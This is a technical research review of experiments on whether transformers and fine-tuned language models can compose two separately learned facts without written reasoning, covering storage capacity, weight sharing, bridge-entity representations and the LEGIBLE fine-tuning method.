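If composition requires two copies of each fact, a model should reach its storage capacity with fewer facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* tests this using Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that well-trained transformers can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. The experiments used Llama-style models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters and invented profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 people. Each person had 17 relations to randomly chosen people and four other properties, such as a city of birth. The models trained on every fact as a one-hop question, and on ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question.

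The paper gives formulas for the storage each solution needs. The table applies them to 10,000 people, leaving out the four properties. Each name takes 38.5 bits because there are 4 × 10¹¹ possible names. Each relation takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

| What the model stores | Bits per person | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | 264 | 1.3 million |
| Each fact twice | 490 | 2.5 million |
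| Every two-hop answer separately | 3,879 | 19 million |

The researchers used each model's loss to estimate how much information it stored under each of these assumptions. Assuming that each fact was stored twice brought the estimates much closer to 2 bits per parameter than either alternative did. Models that wrote out the bridge entity learned more than they could have if they had stored every fact twice, which suggests that they stored each fact about once.

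The estimate depends on a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, but in the main experiments, models trained only on single facts stored about 1.6. If that is the real limit for these models, the results would be consistent with somewhat less than two copies of the facts. Models with 12 layers instead of four also gave less consistent results, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the training settings for the smaller models. The evidence favors double storage over the two alternatives but doesn't rule out a partial second copy.

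The paper also tested leaving particular people, relations or facts out of two-hop training. Without written reasoning, the models answered new combinations of practised facts but failed whenever a question used a component in a position where they had not practised it. They also failed when that position was the first hop, which seems to contradict the results of Ye and colleagues.

The wording of the questions may explain the difference. In the random-graph task, the model has to predict "Michelle" right after "Barack's wife", which is where the two-hop question needs her. Here, a single question reads "What was Barack's wife?", and the model doesn't have to answer until after the question mark. So training on single facts doesn't teach the model to represent Michelle in its state at "wife". This might also explain why classifiers trained on the hidden states were not much better at finding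 the bridge in models that composed than in models that memorised. The small models were also close to their storage limits, which may have left little room for a more general first lookup.

Limited storage can also prevent a model from composing facts that it was trained on as both first and second hops. When the researchers reduced the number of relations from 17 to four, each two-hop question appeared 2.5 times as often in training as each single fact. Small models used up their storage on memorised two-hop answers, learned almost none of the single facts, and answered none of the held-out questions correctly. They had enough parameters to do better by composing, but learning the single facts would first have meant forgetting some memorised answers, which would have raised the loss.

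### People who never appear in chains

These experiments used random symbols or fixed question templates. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied text would help. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. For one group of these people, they added text that linked facts about different people. The other group was held out and appeared only in ordinary biographies. Friends and enemies always belonged to the same group, so no held-out person appeared in the added text, even as a bridge.

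Karmim and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch with nine kinds of added data. They varied whether the data used sentences or subject–relation–object triples, and whether two-hop examples named the bridge. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about 75% of the people in the first group and tested them on the other 25% and on the held-out group. The table shows five of the nine conditions.

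| Added data | Two-hop accuracy, people in chains | Two-hop accuracy, held-out people | Single-fact accuracy, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Two-hop sentences without the bridge | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Two-hop triples without the bridge | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Two-hop sentences and triples, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% | 82% |

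Two-hop accuracy for held-out people was 1–2% in all nine conditions. Some models had forgotten many single facts about these people, which could account for part of the failure. But a Llama-style model trained with two-hop triples that omitted the bridge recalled 99% of the single facts and still scored only 1% on two-hop questions. Without added data, GPT-2 models with 124 million to 774 million parameters all scored 1% on the held-out group, so increasing model size didn't help.

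The 76% is weaker evidence of composition than it looks, because the people it was measured on were new to fine-tuning but had appeared in two-hop examples during pretraining. A model could have memorised some of their two-hop answers then and learned during fine-tuning to give them when asked. That would fit two other results: adding data that always named the bridge didn't help, and accuracy on three-hop questions was near chance even for people in chains. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people, not a general way to compose facts.

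The experiment also can't show which hop failed, because every chain about held-out people uses two facts the model saw only on their own. The first hop is harder here than in the random graph, where an out-of-distribution route to Michelle can end up producing the same representation of her as the many in-distribution routes. No training chain in the biographies leads to or through a held-out person, so the model has no practised representation of that person as a bridge to match.

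### A proof for one layer

The most formal result on separately learned facts comes from Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. The reversal curse is the failure of a model that has learned "Tom is the parent of John" to infer that John is Tom's child. They extended their analysis of this failure to chains. For some sets of three entities, the model trains on A → B, B → C and the indirect link A ⇝ C. For others, it sees only the two direct links, and the test is whether it can predict C after "A ⇝". They proved that, as training continues,

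p(B | A →) → 1,  p(C | B →) → 1,  p(C | A ⇝) ≤ 1/M,

where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The model learns both facts almost perfectly but does no better than chance on the chain.

The proof assumes a one-layer transformer, three-token sequences, weights that start at zero, and a last token that doesn't attend to itself. The model can then attend only to the first token, so its prediction depends only on that token's row of a score matrix. Training on B → C changes B's row but not A's, so it can't raise A's score for C.

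These assumptions make the theorem narrower than it sounds. Because the relation token has no effect on the prediction, "A →" and "A ⇝" always produce the same answer, so the model couldn't fit both A → B and A ⇝ C even if it were trained on them. It also has only one layer, so it has no later layer in which to do a second lookup. The theorem shows that learning two links separately needn't create a direct association between A and C, but it doesn't explain why a deeper model fails to compose the links.

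Zhu and colleagues did test deeper models. They trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 140 complete sets and only the direct links of 60 others. It did no better than guessing on the indirect links left out of training. The storage explanation predicts this too, because each entity belongs to only one set, so no training chain uses the tested facts. The model succeeded only when the names followed a pattern, such as A7, B7 and C7. It could then answer by keeping the number and changing the letter, without looking up either fact.

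### Comparing facts from the same layers

On comparison questions, a model can reason with facts it has seen only on their own. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on facts about 1,000 entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute took one of 20 values. Training included comparisons that used 90% of these facts, while the other 10% appeared only alone. Accuracy on comparisons between these out-of-distribution facts rose late in training.

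In the finished model, the lower layers retrieve both values, each at its entity's position. The model also prepares the possible answers, such as "younger", "contemporary" and "older", at the attribute's position. The upper layers then compare the values and select an answer. Because both lookups use the same layers, the model needs only one copy of each fact and can use out-of-distribution facts in the same way as the rest. Weight sharing is meant to give composition the same advantage by letting both hops use one store of facts.

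The transfer also doesn't seem to require single facts and comparisons to begin the same way. Wang and colleagues put the entity before the attribute in single facts and the attribute first in comparisons, but the model finds the value in both cases. This makes it less likely that composition fails only because the second fact appears in an unfamiliar format.

The common store can even acquire facts that are absent from the training data. In a harder version, Wang and colleagues removed the single facts about the out-of-distribution entities and trained the model on comparisons between those entities and in-distribution ones. The model inferred most of the missing values and correctly answered 99.3% of the test comparisons between out-of-distribution entities.

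## Sharing weights or representations between the two hops

Models can compare facts that appeared only separately in training, because both lookups use the same layers. Composition can get the same advantage in two ways. One is to run both hops on the same weights, so that there is only one store of facts. The other is to represent the bridge entity the same way whether it arrives as a word or as a hidden state, so that a lookup trained on "Michelle was born in" also works after "Barack's wife".

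These repairs also test why second hops fail. With shared weights, any fact stored in the lower layers is also stored in the upper ones. If second hops failed only because the upper layers lacked copies of the facts, a weight-sharing model should be able to use out-of-distribution facts as second hops as soon as it can compose at all. Any remaining failure must have another cause, most likely that the second lookup can't use the first hop's representation of the bridge entity.

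### One store of facts

Wang and colleagues gave layers 5 to 8 of their eight-layer model the same weights as layers 1 to 4 and trained it at an inferred-to-atomic ratio of 12.6. It learned to answer questions built from two out-of-distribution facts, which their ordinary model never did. The improvement can't come from extra capacity, because sharing halved the number of layer weights. Accuracy on these questions still rose much more slowly than on unseen in-distribution questions. Once the model had memorised the individual facts, both halves had the weights that stored them, so a missing second copy can't explain the delay.

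*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports results for the same kind of sharing on all four types of question, at a ratio of 7.2. The looped model, trained for 1.2 million steps, did far better than the paper's standard model on questions with an out-of-distribution second hop.

| Looped model and data | Both hops in-distribution | Only the second hop out-of-distribution | Only the first hop out-of-distribution | Both out-of-distribution |
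|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, random graph | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, random graph | 100% | 83% | 99% | 54% |
| GPT-2-style, Wikidata | 100% | 79% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 99% | 74% | 98% | 62% |

The Wikidata rows use real facts, written in natural language, about 100 well-connected people and their neighbours in the knowledge graph. There is only about one fact per entity, but so many chains pass through those 100 people that the ratio could have reached 9.6 without invented facts. To make guessing harder, the researchers capped each answer at a fifth of the questions with a given pair of relations.

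Accuracy in the last column is lower than the two before it would suggest. If the two hops failed independently, the Llama-style model on the random graph should answer about 82% of the questions with two out-of-distribution facts correctly (83% of 99%), but it got 54%. The other three rows have smaller shortfalls. One possible explanation is that an out-of-distribution first hop produces a slightly unusual representation of the bridge, which makes the second lookup less reliable when the fact was never used as a second hop in training. The exact figures are uncertain, since an appendix reports 80% for the shared model when only the first hop is out-of-distribution and 60% when both are. Depth also matters. A four-layer looped model trained unstably and reached only about 10% on questions with two out-of-distribution facts, while models with 16 and 24 layers learned faster and more reliably.

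The paper also measured how closely the bridge resembles an ordinary input. The embedding of "Michelle" is the vector the model receives as input when her name appears in the text. In the looped model, the state at "wife" at the end of the first pass had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with this embedding, compared with 0.35 at the same layer of the standard model. One layer later, the looped model's state had a similarity of 0.81 with the state that "Michelle" produces after the first layer when the model processes a single fact. In the standard model this similarity was about zero, but the difference is partly due to the architecture, since the standard model's first and fifth layers have different weights and would not be expected to produce similar states.

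The match at the end of the first pass needn't be close, as the second relation shows. The state at "born in" had a similarity of only 0.31 with the relation's embedding, but one layer later its similarity with its counterpart in the single fact was 0.85. The first shared layer seems to remove much of the difference.

The same paper's other fix, training the upper layers on hidden states, also relied on a consistent format. The researchers applied it only after the standard model's 3.5-million-step run, because a model's hidden states for the same entity aren't consistent enough to train on until it can handle out-of-distribution first hops.

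### More passes through the same layers

Kohli and colleagues trained a model on the random-graph task at a ratio of 7.2, running the same four layers one, two, four or eight times per question. With one pass, the model never learned to compose out-of-distribution facts. With two passes it took about 7,000 epochs, and with four about 2,000. Four passes also took fewer hours of training than two, even though each step requires more computation. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, failed however long it trained.

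More passes may help partly because some lookups are slow. In a two-pass model, the first lookup must finish within four layers to leave a full pass for the second. Extra passes would let a bridge entity that appears later still reach the layers that hold the second fact.

In the four-pass model, accuracy on out-of-distribution questions began to rise only after accuracy on in-distribution questions was nearly perfect. The same order occurred in Wang and colleagues' shared model, which again suggests that out-of-distribution accuracy depends on something a shared store doesn't provide.

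### The right bridge in the wrong format

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, isolated what was missing in their own looped model. They generated two random graphs with the same 50 relations but different entities, 500 in each, and gave every entity ten facts. The model trained on all 10,000 single facts from both graphs, and on 10,000 two-hop questions from the first graph only. Two-hop questions from the second graph are a harder test than the usual one, because no two-hop training question includes any of that graph's entities.

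After 3,000 epochs, the model answered all its training questions correctly, but only 71.1% of the unseen questions about the first graph and 8.3% of those about the second. Fu and colleagues then checked each requirement for composition:

- The facts were in the store. Reading the output after one pass gave the right answer to every single-fact question.
- The first hop worked. After one pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of essentially 1 in both graphs.
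- The format was off. The bridge state had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with the bridge's embedding in the first graph and 0.27 in the second.

To test whether the format was responsible, they changed the state at the first relation between the two passes, without any further training:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the most probable token.

Accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and accuracy on both graphs came close to 100% with α at about 0.5. This is the most direct evidence that a model can store both facts, find the right bridge and still fail because the second lookup can't read it. The intervention resembles hidden chain-of-thought, since it feeds the model's best guess at the bridge back in as if it had appeared in the text.

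The cosine similarities by themselves are much weaker evidence, because they differ by only 0.06 between the graphs while accuracy differs by more than 60 percentage points. Longer training might also have fixed the format without any intervention. The ratio in this experiment was only 2, and Kohli and colleagues' model with two passes needed more than twice as many epochs at a ratio of 7.2.

Fu and colleagues built the correction into a new architecture, DiscoLoop. Between passes, it adds a weighted average of all the token embeddings to each state, using the probability the model assigns to each token at that point as the weight. DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy on both graphs, while an ordinary transformer with twice as many layer weights stayed below 20% on the first and near zero on the second. When the researchers wrote the facts and questions as English sentences, DiscoLoop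 still reached about 95% on the second graph, including on questions that name the relations in reverse order, such as "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?"

The looped design also lets one read an answer after the first pass, which gives an unusually direct view of the switch from memorising to composing. Early in training, one pass was enough to answer every two-hop training question, but accuracy on unseen questions was near zero, so the model had memorised the answers rather than composed them. Later, first-pass accuracy on the training questions fell sharply just as accuracy on unseen questions rose sharply. In DiscoLoop this happened at around epoch 500, earlier and more abruptly than in the plain looped model.

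### Practising facts in second place

A model can also learn to use out-of-distribution facts as second hops without weight sharing. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) kept a standard eight-layer model and changed only how the training data present single facts. It added a second version of each fact, with a meaningless placeholder in front and no chains in the new examples. In "placeholder, Michelle, born in", Michelle's name takes the position that "wife" has in "Barack, wife, born in". At that position, a model that composes two facts represents Michelle as the bridge.

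On a graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, at a ratio of 12.6, the model eventually answered all the questions built from out-of-distribution facts. Without the extra examples it stayed near zero. Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the new training data:

| Change to the training data | Result on out-of-distribution questions |
|---|---|
| Placeholder versions of out-of-distribution facts only | fails |
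| Placeholder versions of all in-distribution and some out-of-distribution facts | partial success |
| All placeholder versions, but no two-hop examples | fails, as do in-distribution questions |

The first row is the most informative. Giving the out-of-distribution facts practice in the right position did not work, so such practice is not enough to store a fact where the second hop can use it. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the in-distribution facts help because the model sees them both as second hops in real chains and behind placeholders, so it can learn to treat the two alike. It can then handle an out-of-distribution fact behind a placeholder in the same way.

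This fits the storage explanation if the model ends up using one upper-layer lookup for both formats. But a placeholder doesn't force the upper layers to store anything, since the lower layers could retrieve the answer as they do for ordinary single facts. Venuto and Venuto didn't examine hidden states, so the location of these facts is unknown. They do show that a standard transformer can compose facts it has never seen in a chain, so the architecture alone doesn't cause the failure.

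On the full graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy rose later and was still short of perfect when training ended, and the version with only some of the out-of-distribution facts failed altogether. Venuto and Venuto attribute this to the lower density of the larger graph. But they trained both models for the same number of steps, so the model trained on the larger graph made only about a tenth as many passes through its training data. Since Wang and colleagues found that the delay in epochs hardly depends on the number of entities, that model may have needed more training.

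### Mapping each bridge to itself

The identity bridge, which consists of examples such as "Michelle" → "Michelle" from the earlier proof about one-layer models, targets the format more directly. Lin and colleagues argue that standard training data never require a model's representation of Michelle as the output of one lookup to resemble its representation of Michelle as the input to another. They tested this on a GPT-2-style model trained on single facts by replacing the state at "Michelle" in "Michelle was born in" with the state at "wife" in "Barack's wife". If the model treated the two states as equivalent, it should have produced 1964, but it failed completely on out-of-distribution questions.

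Identity examples improve two-hop accuracy for the bridge entities they cover. When Lin and colleagues kept the identity examples for only some of the bridges and removed or scrambled the rest, accuracy closely followed the share they had kept. So the model doesn't learn from examples for some entities that outputs and inputs are interchangeable for all of them.

It also doesn't seem to learn composition. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern of scores in GPT-2 as in the one-layer model, which takes the shortcut from Barack directly to 1964. Venuto and Venuto adapted the method to their graph, where all 20 relations can appear in either hop, and accuracy was zero on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions. Their version wasn't an exact replication, but the result continues the decline that Lin and colleagues saw as the number of relations rose from one to nine. For chains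 of three facts, identity examples weren't enough even in the one-layer model, which also needed training on two-hop questions.

Lin and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in pretrained language models. These models can already repeat an entity when asked to, so they may have learned something like an identity bridge from ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned them on single facts and then used prompts that left out the first relation, such as asking where a novel was born instead of where its author was born. On these prompts, the probability of the right city had risen clearly for questions the models had learned to answer correctly, but only slightly for questions they still got wrong. One would expect this if the models had directly associated the novel with the city. But the result is only a correlation, and a model that composed the facts could also have formed the association.

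Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights may lead to a solution closer to composition, since accuracy rose as the states for "Barack's wife" and "Michelle" converged. But Lin and colleagues judged this convergence mainly from two-dimensional plots and didn't test whether the model used those states as a bridge.

The identity bridge, an intervention designed to align the bridge entity's two roles, raised accuracy on out-of-distribution questions, as the format explanation predicts, but the model answered them without a second lookup. A repair that raises accuracy therefore supports an explanation only if there is also evidence of how the repaired model works, such as the evidence Fu and colleagues got by changing a single state between the passes.

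### What a model learns during the delay

He and colleagues asked whether the long wait for out-of-distribution accuracy produces a better reasoner. They trained weight-sharing transformers on the 2,000-entity graph at a ratio of 18, which is high enough for in-distribution composition to develop early. They then used the logit lens to check whether the model recovered the correct bridge on questions built from two out-of-distribution facts. Training went through three stages:

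1. By about 100,000 steps, the model had fitted its training data.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to recover the right bridge consistently in its middle layers.
3. It then learned to use the bridge to find the answer, and accuracy stabilised only after a million steps.

In a second run, they added training chains for every out-of-distribution fact used in the test questions. Each chain combined one such fact, in the same hop position as in the test, with an in-distribution fact. The test questions themselves did not appear in training. Within 300,000 steps, the model answered the test questions, and it recovered the correct bridge whenever its answer was correct. He and colleagues conclude that the slow and fast models reason in the same way, and that during the long delay the model only connects memorised facts to a path that already exists.

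The comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because the added chains put facts previously seen only on their own in the position where the test needs them, so they were no longer out-of-distribution there. This made the test close to the ordinary one on unseen in-distribution questions, which models pass early at this ratio. The result does show that the extra 700,000 steps weren't necessary for the path to form. But "the same path" here means that the logit lens shows the same bridge in both models, which is a fairly coarse comparison.

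In a third run, He and colleagues added chains only for facts that the test used as second hops. Accuracy on unseen questions again rose long after the model had fitted its training data, which is grokking by the usual definition. But they couldn't find the correct bridge in the middle layers with the lens, even when the model answered correctly. They call this fake grokking. The lens can miss a bridge that a model represents in an unfamiliar way, so this evidence alone wouldn't show that the model wasn't composing.

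A transfer test makes their interpretation more convincing. He and colleagues added 2,000 new facts that linked existing entities through existing relations. They fine-tuned the models on these facts, 8,000 of the old ones, and all the two-hop questions that could be built from those 8,000. The new facts didn't appear in any chain.

| Chains added in the original training | When out-of-distribution answers became reliable | Correct bridge found | New facts as first hops | New facts as second hops |
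|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | after 1 million steps | yes | work at once | fail |
| For both hops | within 300,000 steps | yes | work at once | fail |
| For second hops only | late | no | fail | fail |

The model without a readable bridge learned the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. The other two models could immediately use a new fact as a first hop, and the million-step model did no better than the fast one. He and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding data because each run takes so long, so they can't say how common this kind of late accuracy is or what causes it.

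The failure on second hops is surprising because the models recovered the right bridge and, since they share weights, the second pass uses the same weights that store the new fact. The most likely explanation is again the format. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer "Michelle was born in" from Michelle's embedding, but a second hop has to start from a hidden state that only partly resembles it. Closing that gap may have taken most of the million steps for the original out-of-distribution facts. Fu and colleagues' intervention, which He and colleagues didn't try, could test this. If mixing in the embedding made the new facts work immediately as second hops, the format would be the cause.

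These results weaken the claim that delayed generalisation marks the arrival of a reasoning skill. A late rise in accuracy can mean that more facts have become usable in an existing circuit, or that the model has found some other way to answer. Even a model that reliably composes thousands of old facts doesn't have a rule it can apply to any new fact it learns. But at a ratio of 18, in-distribution composition was present almost from the start, so He and colleagues studied only what happened after the circuit had formed. At lower ratios, in-distribution composition comes late, so the delay includes the circuit's formation. He and colleagues also limit their conclusions to weight-sharing models.

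Kohli and colleagues' results suggest that looped models do learn something general from in-distribution facts. They trained a looped model on a graph of 200 entities, adding longer chains each time it learned the current length. The model needed more than 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four facts. After that, each extra hop took only a few thousand steps, up to chains of 22, whereas Yao and colleagues' ordinary transformers needed many times more data for each extra hop. A model trained on at most 16 hops with eight passes could answer questions of up to 24 hops when run for more passes. But too many passes made its answers worse, and all these chains used facts that had already appeared in training chains.

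## The two-hop curse in fine-tuned language models

The small transformers described so far start from random weights and are trained only on the experiment's data. A pretrained language model has already been trained on trillions of tokens of text, so it may contain composition circuits before an experiment begins. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of new data. They use invented facts as the new data and check whether the model can chain them.

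### Two invented facts

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of three names, such as Russ, Hay and Showing, for a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 sets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, once with a direct answer and once with written reasoning. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. With 30 paraphrases of every question, this came to 68,580 training examples.

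Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts almost perfectly. They could answer many of the test questions if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they didn't write it out, their accuracy was no better than chance.

Accuracy can miss partial progress, so Balesni and colleagues also measured loss for Llama and Qwen, the two models with public weights. They compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on answers shuffled among the test questions. The two losses stayed almost equal throughout training, so when asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the models gave the correct answer hardly more probability than the birthplace of anyone else's spouse. Llama's accuracy without written reasoning also stayed at chance when they removed either the examples of written reasoning or all the two-hop examples from the training data.

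Both facts in every test question are out-of-distribution in the sense used in the random-graph experiments. Two-hop examples were also sparse, with two single facts and one two-hop question for each practised bridge. That is an inferred-to-atomic ratio of 0.5, while Wang and colleagues used ratios of 3.6 to 18. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this low ratio may have put too little pressure on the models to compose facts, but add that ordinary pretraining text may not have a higher one.

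A higher ratio might not have been enough. In the random graph, accuracy on questions built from two out-of-distribution facts was zero at every ratio. Only one route leads to each bridge in the invented families, so the training data never showed two phrases for the same person leading to the same answer. Llama also made only one pass through the data, or about 4,300 steps, without weight decay, whereas small transformers have needed hundreds of thousands of steps to compose reliably. The experiment therefore can't rule out composition that would appear with longer training.

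### Changing where the facts are and what the bridge looks like

Storage order was one possible cause of the failure, but chance accuracy already counts against it as the only one, since about half the pairs should be in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues also tested it directly in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

1. They taught the model the marriages while updating only layers 0–12.
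2. They taught it the birthplaces while updating only layers 12–24.
3. They trained all layers on the two-hop examples.

They went through these stages twice to limit forgetting. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Staged training also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at written reasoning, which confounded the test. A more basic problem is that the birthplace training still started from the word "Hay" in the text. It put the fact in higher layers but didn't train those layers to retrieve it from the hidden state that follows "Russ's spouse". In small transformers, training the upper layers directly on such hidden states repaired second hops.

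The second intervention tried to make the bridge appear. Balesni and colleagues added a term to the loss that acted on layer 10, at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux.

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and c sets the strength of the extra term, L_aux. In one version, L_aux was low when the logit lens gave "Hay" a high probability. In the other, it was low when the state pointed in the same direction as the input embedding of "Hay". Neither version raised two-hop accuracy.

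The models learned to produce the right bridge on training questions, but on test questions they did barely better than chance. They had apparently memorised which bridge went with which training question. The result is therefore less informative than it looks, because the later layers had no reliably correct bridge to use on test questions. Balesni and colleagues point out another limitation: the extra term rewards the model for representing the bridge but not for using it to look anything up.

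### Facts that appear together

When Balesni and colleagues put Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace in the same training document, in that order, and changed nothing else, Llama could answer some of the test questions without written reasoning. Extra sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference. Adding facts about three other families lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers.

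This success may not involve a bridge entity. If "Showing" follows "Russ" in a document, ordinary training teaches the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it fits the effect of the extra families, which add many other cities that could follow the same name. Without examining the hidden states, we can't treat the result as evidence of a composition circuit.

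They also gave a copy of Llama that had not been fine-tuned the facts about 11 families in its prompt, in random order. It answered some two-hop questions about them without writing out the bridge. As with other tests that put the facts in the prompt, this is weak evidence that the model can chain stored facts.

### One invented fact and one real one

In another experiment, only the first fact was invented, and the models could have learned the second in pretraining. For example, they learned that an invented person works at a real landmark, then had to name the city where that person works. Average accuracy without written reasoning was about 20%, but it varied widely between types of entity.

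This result changed the paper's main claim. In the 2024 version, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general ability for latent two-hop reasoning and suggested that the limitation might be fundamental, like the reversal curse. Such a limitation would have made models easier to oversee, because they would have to do much of their planning in readable text. In 2025 Balesni and colleagues revised the paper and renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They now say that models fail to compose two invented facts but can compose an invented fact with a real one. They also warn that researchers can overestimate the ability if models succeed on real facts because documents mention those facts together, or underestimate it if models fail on invented facts because the training setup is artificial.

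Part of the 20% comes from guessing. Shi (2026) reran the experiment in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* on 18 sets of 20 invented facts, with 1,380 two-hop questions. The table includes each model's accuracy before it learned anything about the invented people, when every right answer was a guess.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the real entity named in the question |
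|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 11% | 66% |

Llama gained nine percentage points out of a possible 59, and Qwen gained almost nothing. Llama, at least, does have the ability, but after ordinary fine-tuning these models use little of what they have learned about the second hop.

### A bridge learned as an output

Balesni and colleagues propose that the failure comes from a mismatch between the bridge's two roles, like the one Fu and colleagues found in their looped transformer. The model learns Hay as an output in "Russ's spouse is Hay" and as an input in "Hay was born in Showing". A state that makes it predict "Hay" may not let it retrieve Hay's birthplace.

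The hypothesis doesn't by itself explain why real bridges work better than invented ones. One plausible reason is that a real city appears in many pretraining sentences, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, which would push the model to represent it consistently. The invented people didn't appear in pretraining. Their names were also ordinary words, chosen because each is a single token, so the model's existing representation of "Hay" was probably closer to dried grass than to a person.

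### The old entity in the reading window

Shi examined the mismatch directly by changing facts that a model had already learned. For example, one edit changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal, and the model was then tested on the capital of the country where gelato originated. Answering requires combining the new fact with one learned in pretraining, that Portugal's capital is Lisbon. Shi fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each edit, using the new fact and six paraphrases of it.

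After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B stated the new facts correctly 97–100% of the time and gave 86–91% of the second facts correctly. But each answered only 30% of the 213 two-hop questions correctly, down from 51–54% on the same chains with the original facts. For example, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model still answered "Rome" when asked about gelato.

To find which layers use the bridge entity, Shi first replaced the state at the end of the phrase describing it with the state the unedited model produces for the entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Portugal". In Qwen2.5, the replacement worked best in layers 2–10, where it raised accuracy on a separate set of questions from 6% to as much as 20%. Accuracy was 34% when the questions named the entity outright. The replacement had little effect in late layers.

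Shi calls the range of layers in which the model draws on the bridge the reading window. To find where it ends, Shi blocked later positions from attending to the bridge from a chosen layer upwards. The model kept 86% of its correct answers when the block started at layer 22 and 99% when it started at layer 24, so the window ends at about layer 24 of 28.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the bridge representation in this window still mostly resembled the old entity. At layer 24, it was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit. The model had learned to answer "Portugal" when asked where gelato comes from, but the state that the second lookup uses had changed little.

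Replacing only that state restored much of the models' two-hop accuracy. Shi inserted the unedited model's representation of the new entity into the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models. On a sentence-completion version of the questions, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, slightly above the original model's 51% on its own facts. Inserting the representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

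The wrong bridge accounts for most of the failure in Qwen2.5, but fine-tuning seems to have damaged some second facts too, so Shi's conclusion that the second hop is intact and only the bridge is wrong goes slightly too far. The same replacement gave a higher result, 68%, in the unedited Qwen2.5 model. In Llama the difference was larger, with 35–45% after fine-tuning and 57% in the unedited model. Damage to second facts would fit the forgetting that Shi measured elsewhere, where fine-tuned Qwen2.5 lost 17% of the unrelated facts it had known and fine-tuned Llama lost 35%.

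### Training the bridge to look like the new entity

If the bridge has the wrong form, training it to have the right one should make new facts usable. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, does this with two extra loss terms:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep),

L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖².

h(d) is the model's hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of origin of gelato", and e(o) is the unedited model's state for "Portugal" in the neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where the reading window ends. L_keep keeps the corresponding states for three other subjects from changing, so that the edit doesn't also change pizza's country of origin to Portugal. The training data contain no two-hop questions.

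| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LEGIBLE | Model's own original facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38% | 78% | 61% |

The scoring is generous because a model gets credit if the right answer appears anywhere in its short output, for either of two wordings of the question. Under stricter scoring, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B drop to 15%, 50% and 35%, but the order stays the same. The result also doesn't depend on repeating a phrase from training. About a quarter of the test questions contain such a phrase word for word, but LEGIBLE still scored 69% on the rest.

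Shi argues that newly taught facts can compose better than facts from pretraining because many of the model's pretrained facts have the same defect. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5-7B on first-hop facts it already knew, then asked two-hop questions whose second relations were absent from the training data. On questions where the model knew both single facts, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%, so the improvement didn't come from repeating the facts.

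LEGIBLE also raised accuracy on the questions about invented people and real entities, from 17% to 49% in Llama and from 11% to 41% in Qwen2.5. Both models were still much less accurate than when the entity was named.

### What form the second lookup needs

Shi then changed only the method's target for the bridge. The results on the three smaller models help explain why the earlier attempt to supervise the bridge failed.

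| Target for the bridge state | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's state for the new entity in a neutral sentence | 62–71% |
| The model's state when it is about to copy the entity's name | 49–67% |
| The output vector for the entity's name | 22–23% |
| The input embedding of the entity's name | 25–27% |
| The state for an unrelated entity | 15–23% |

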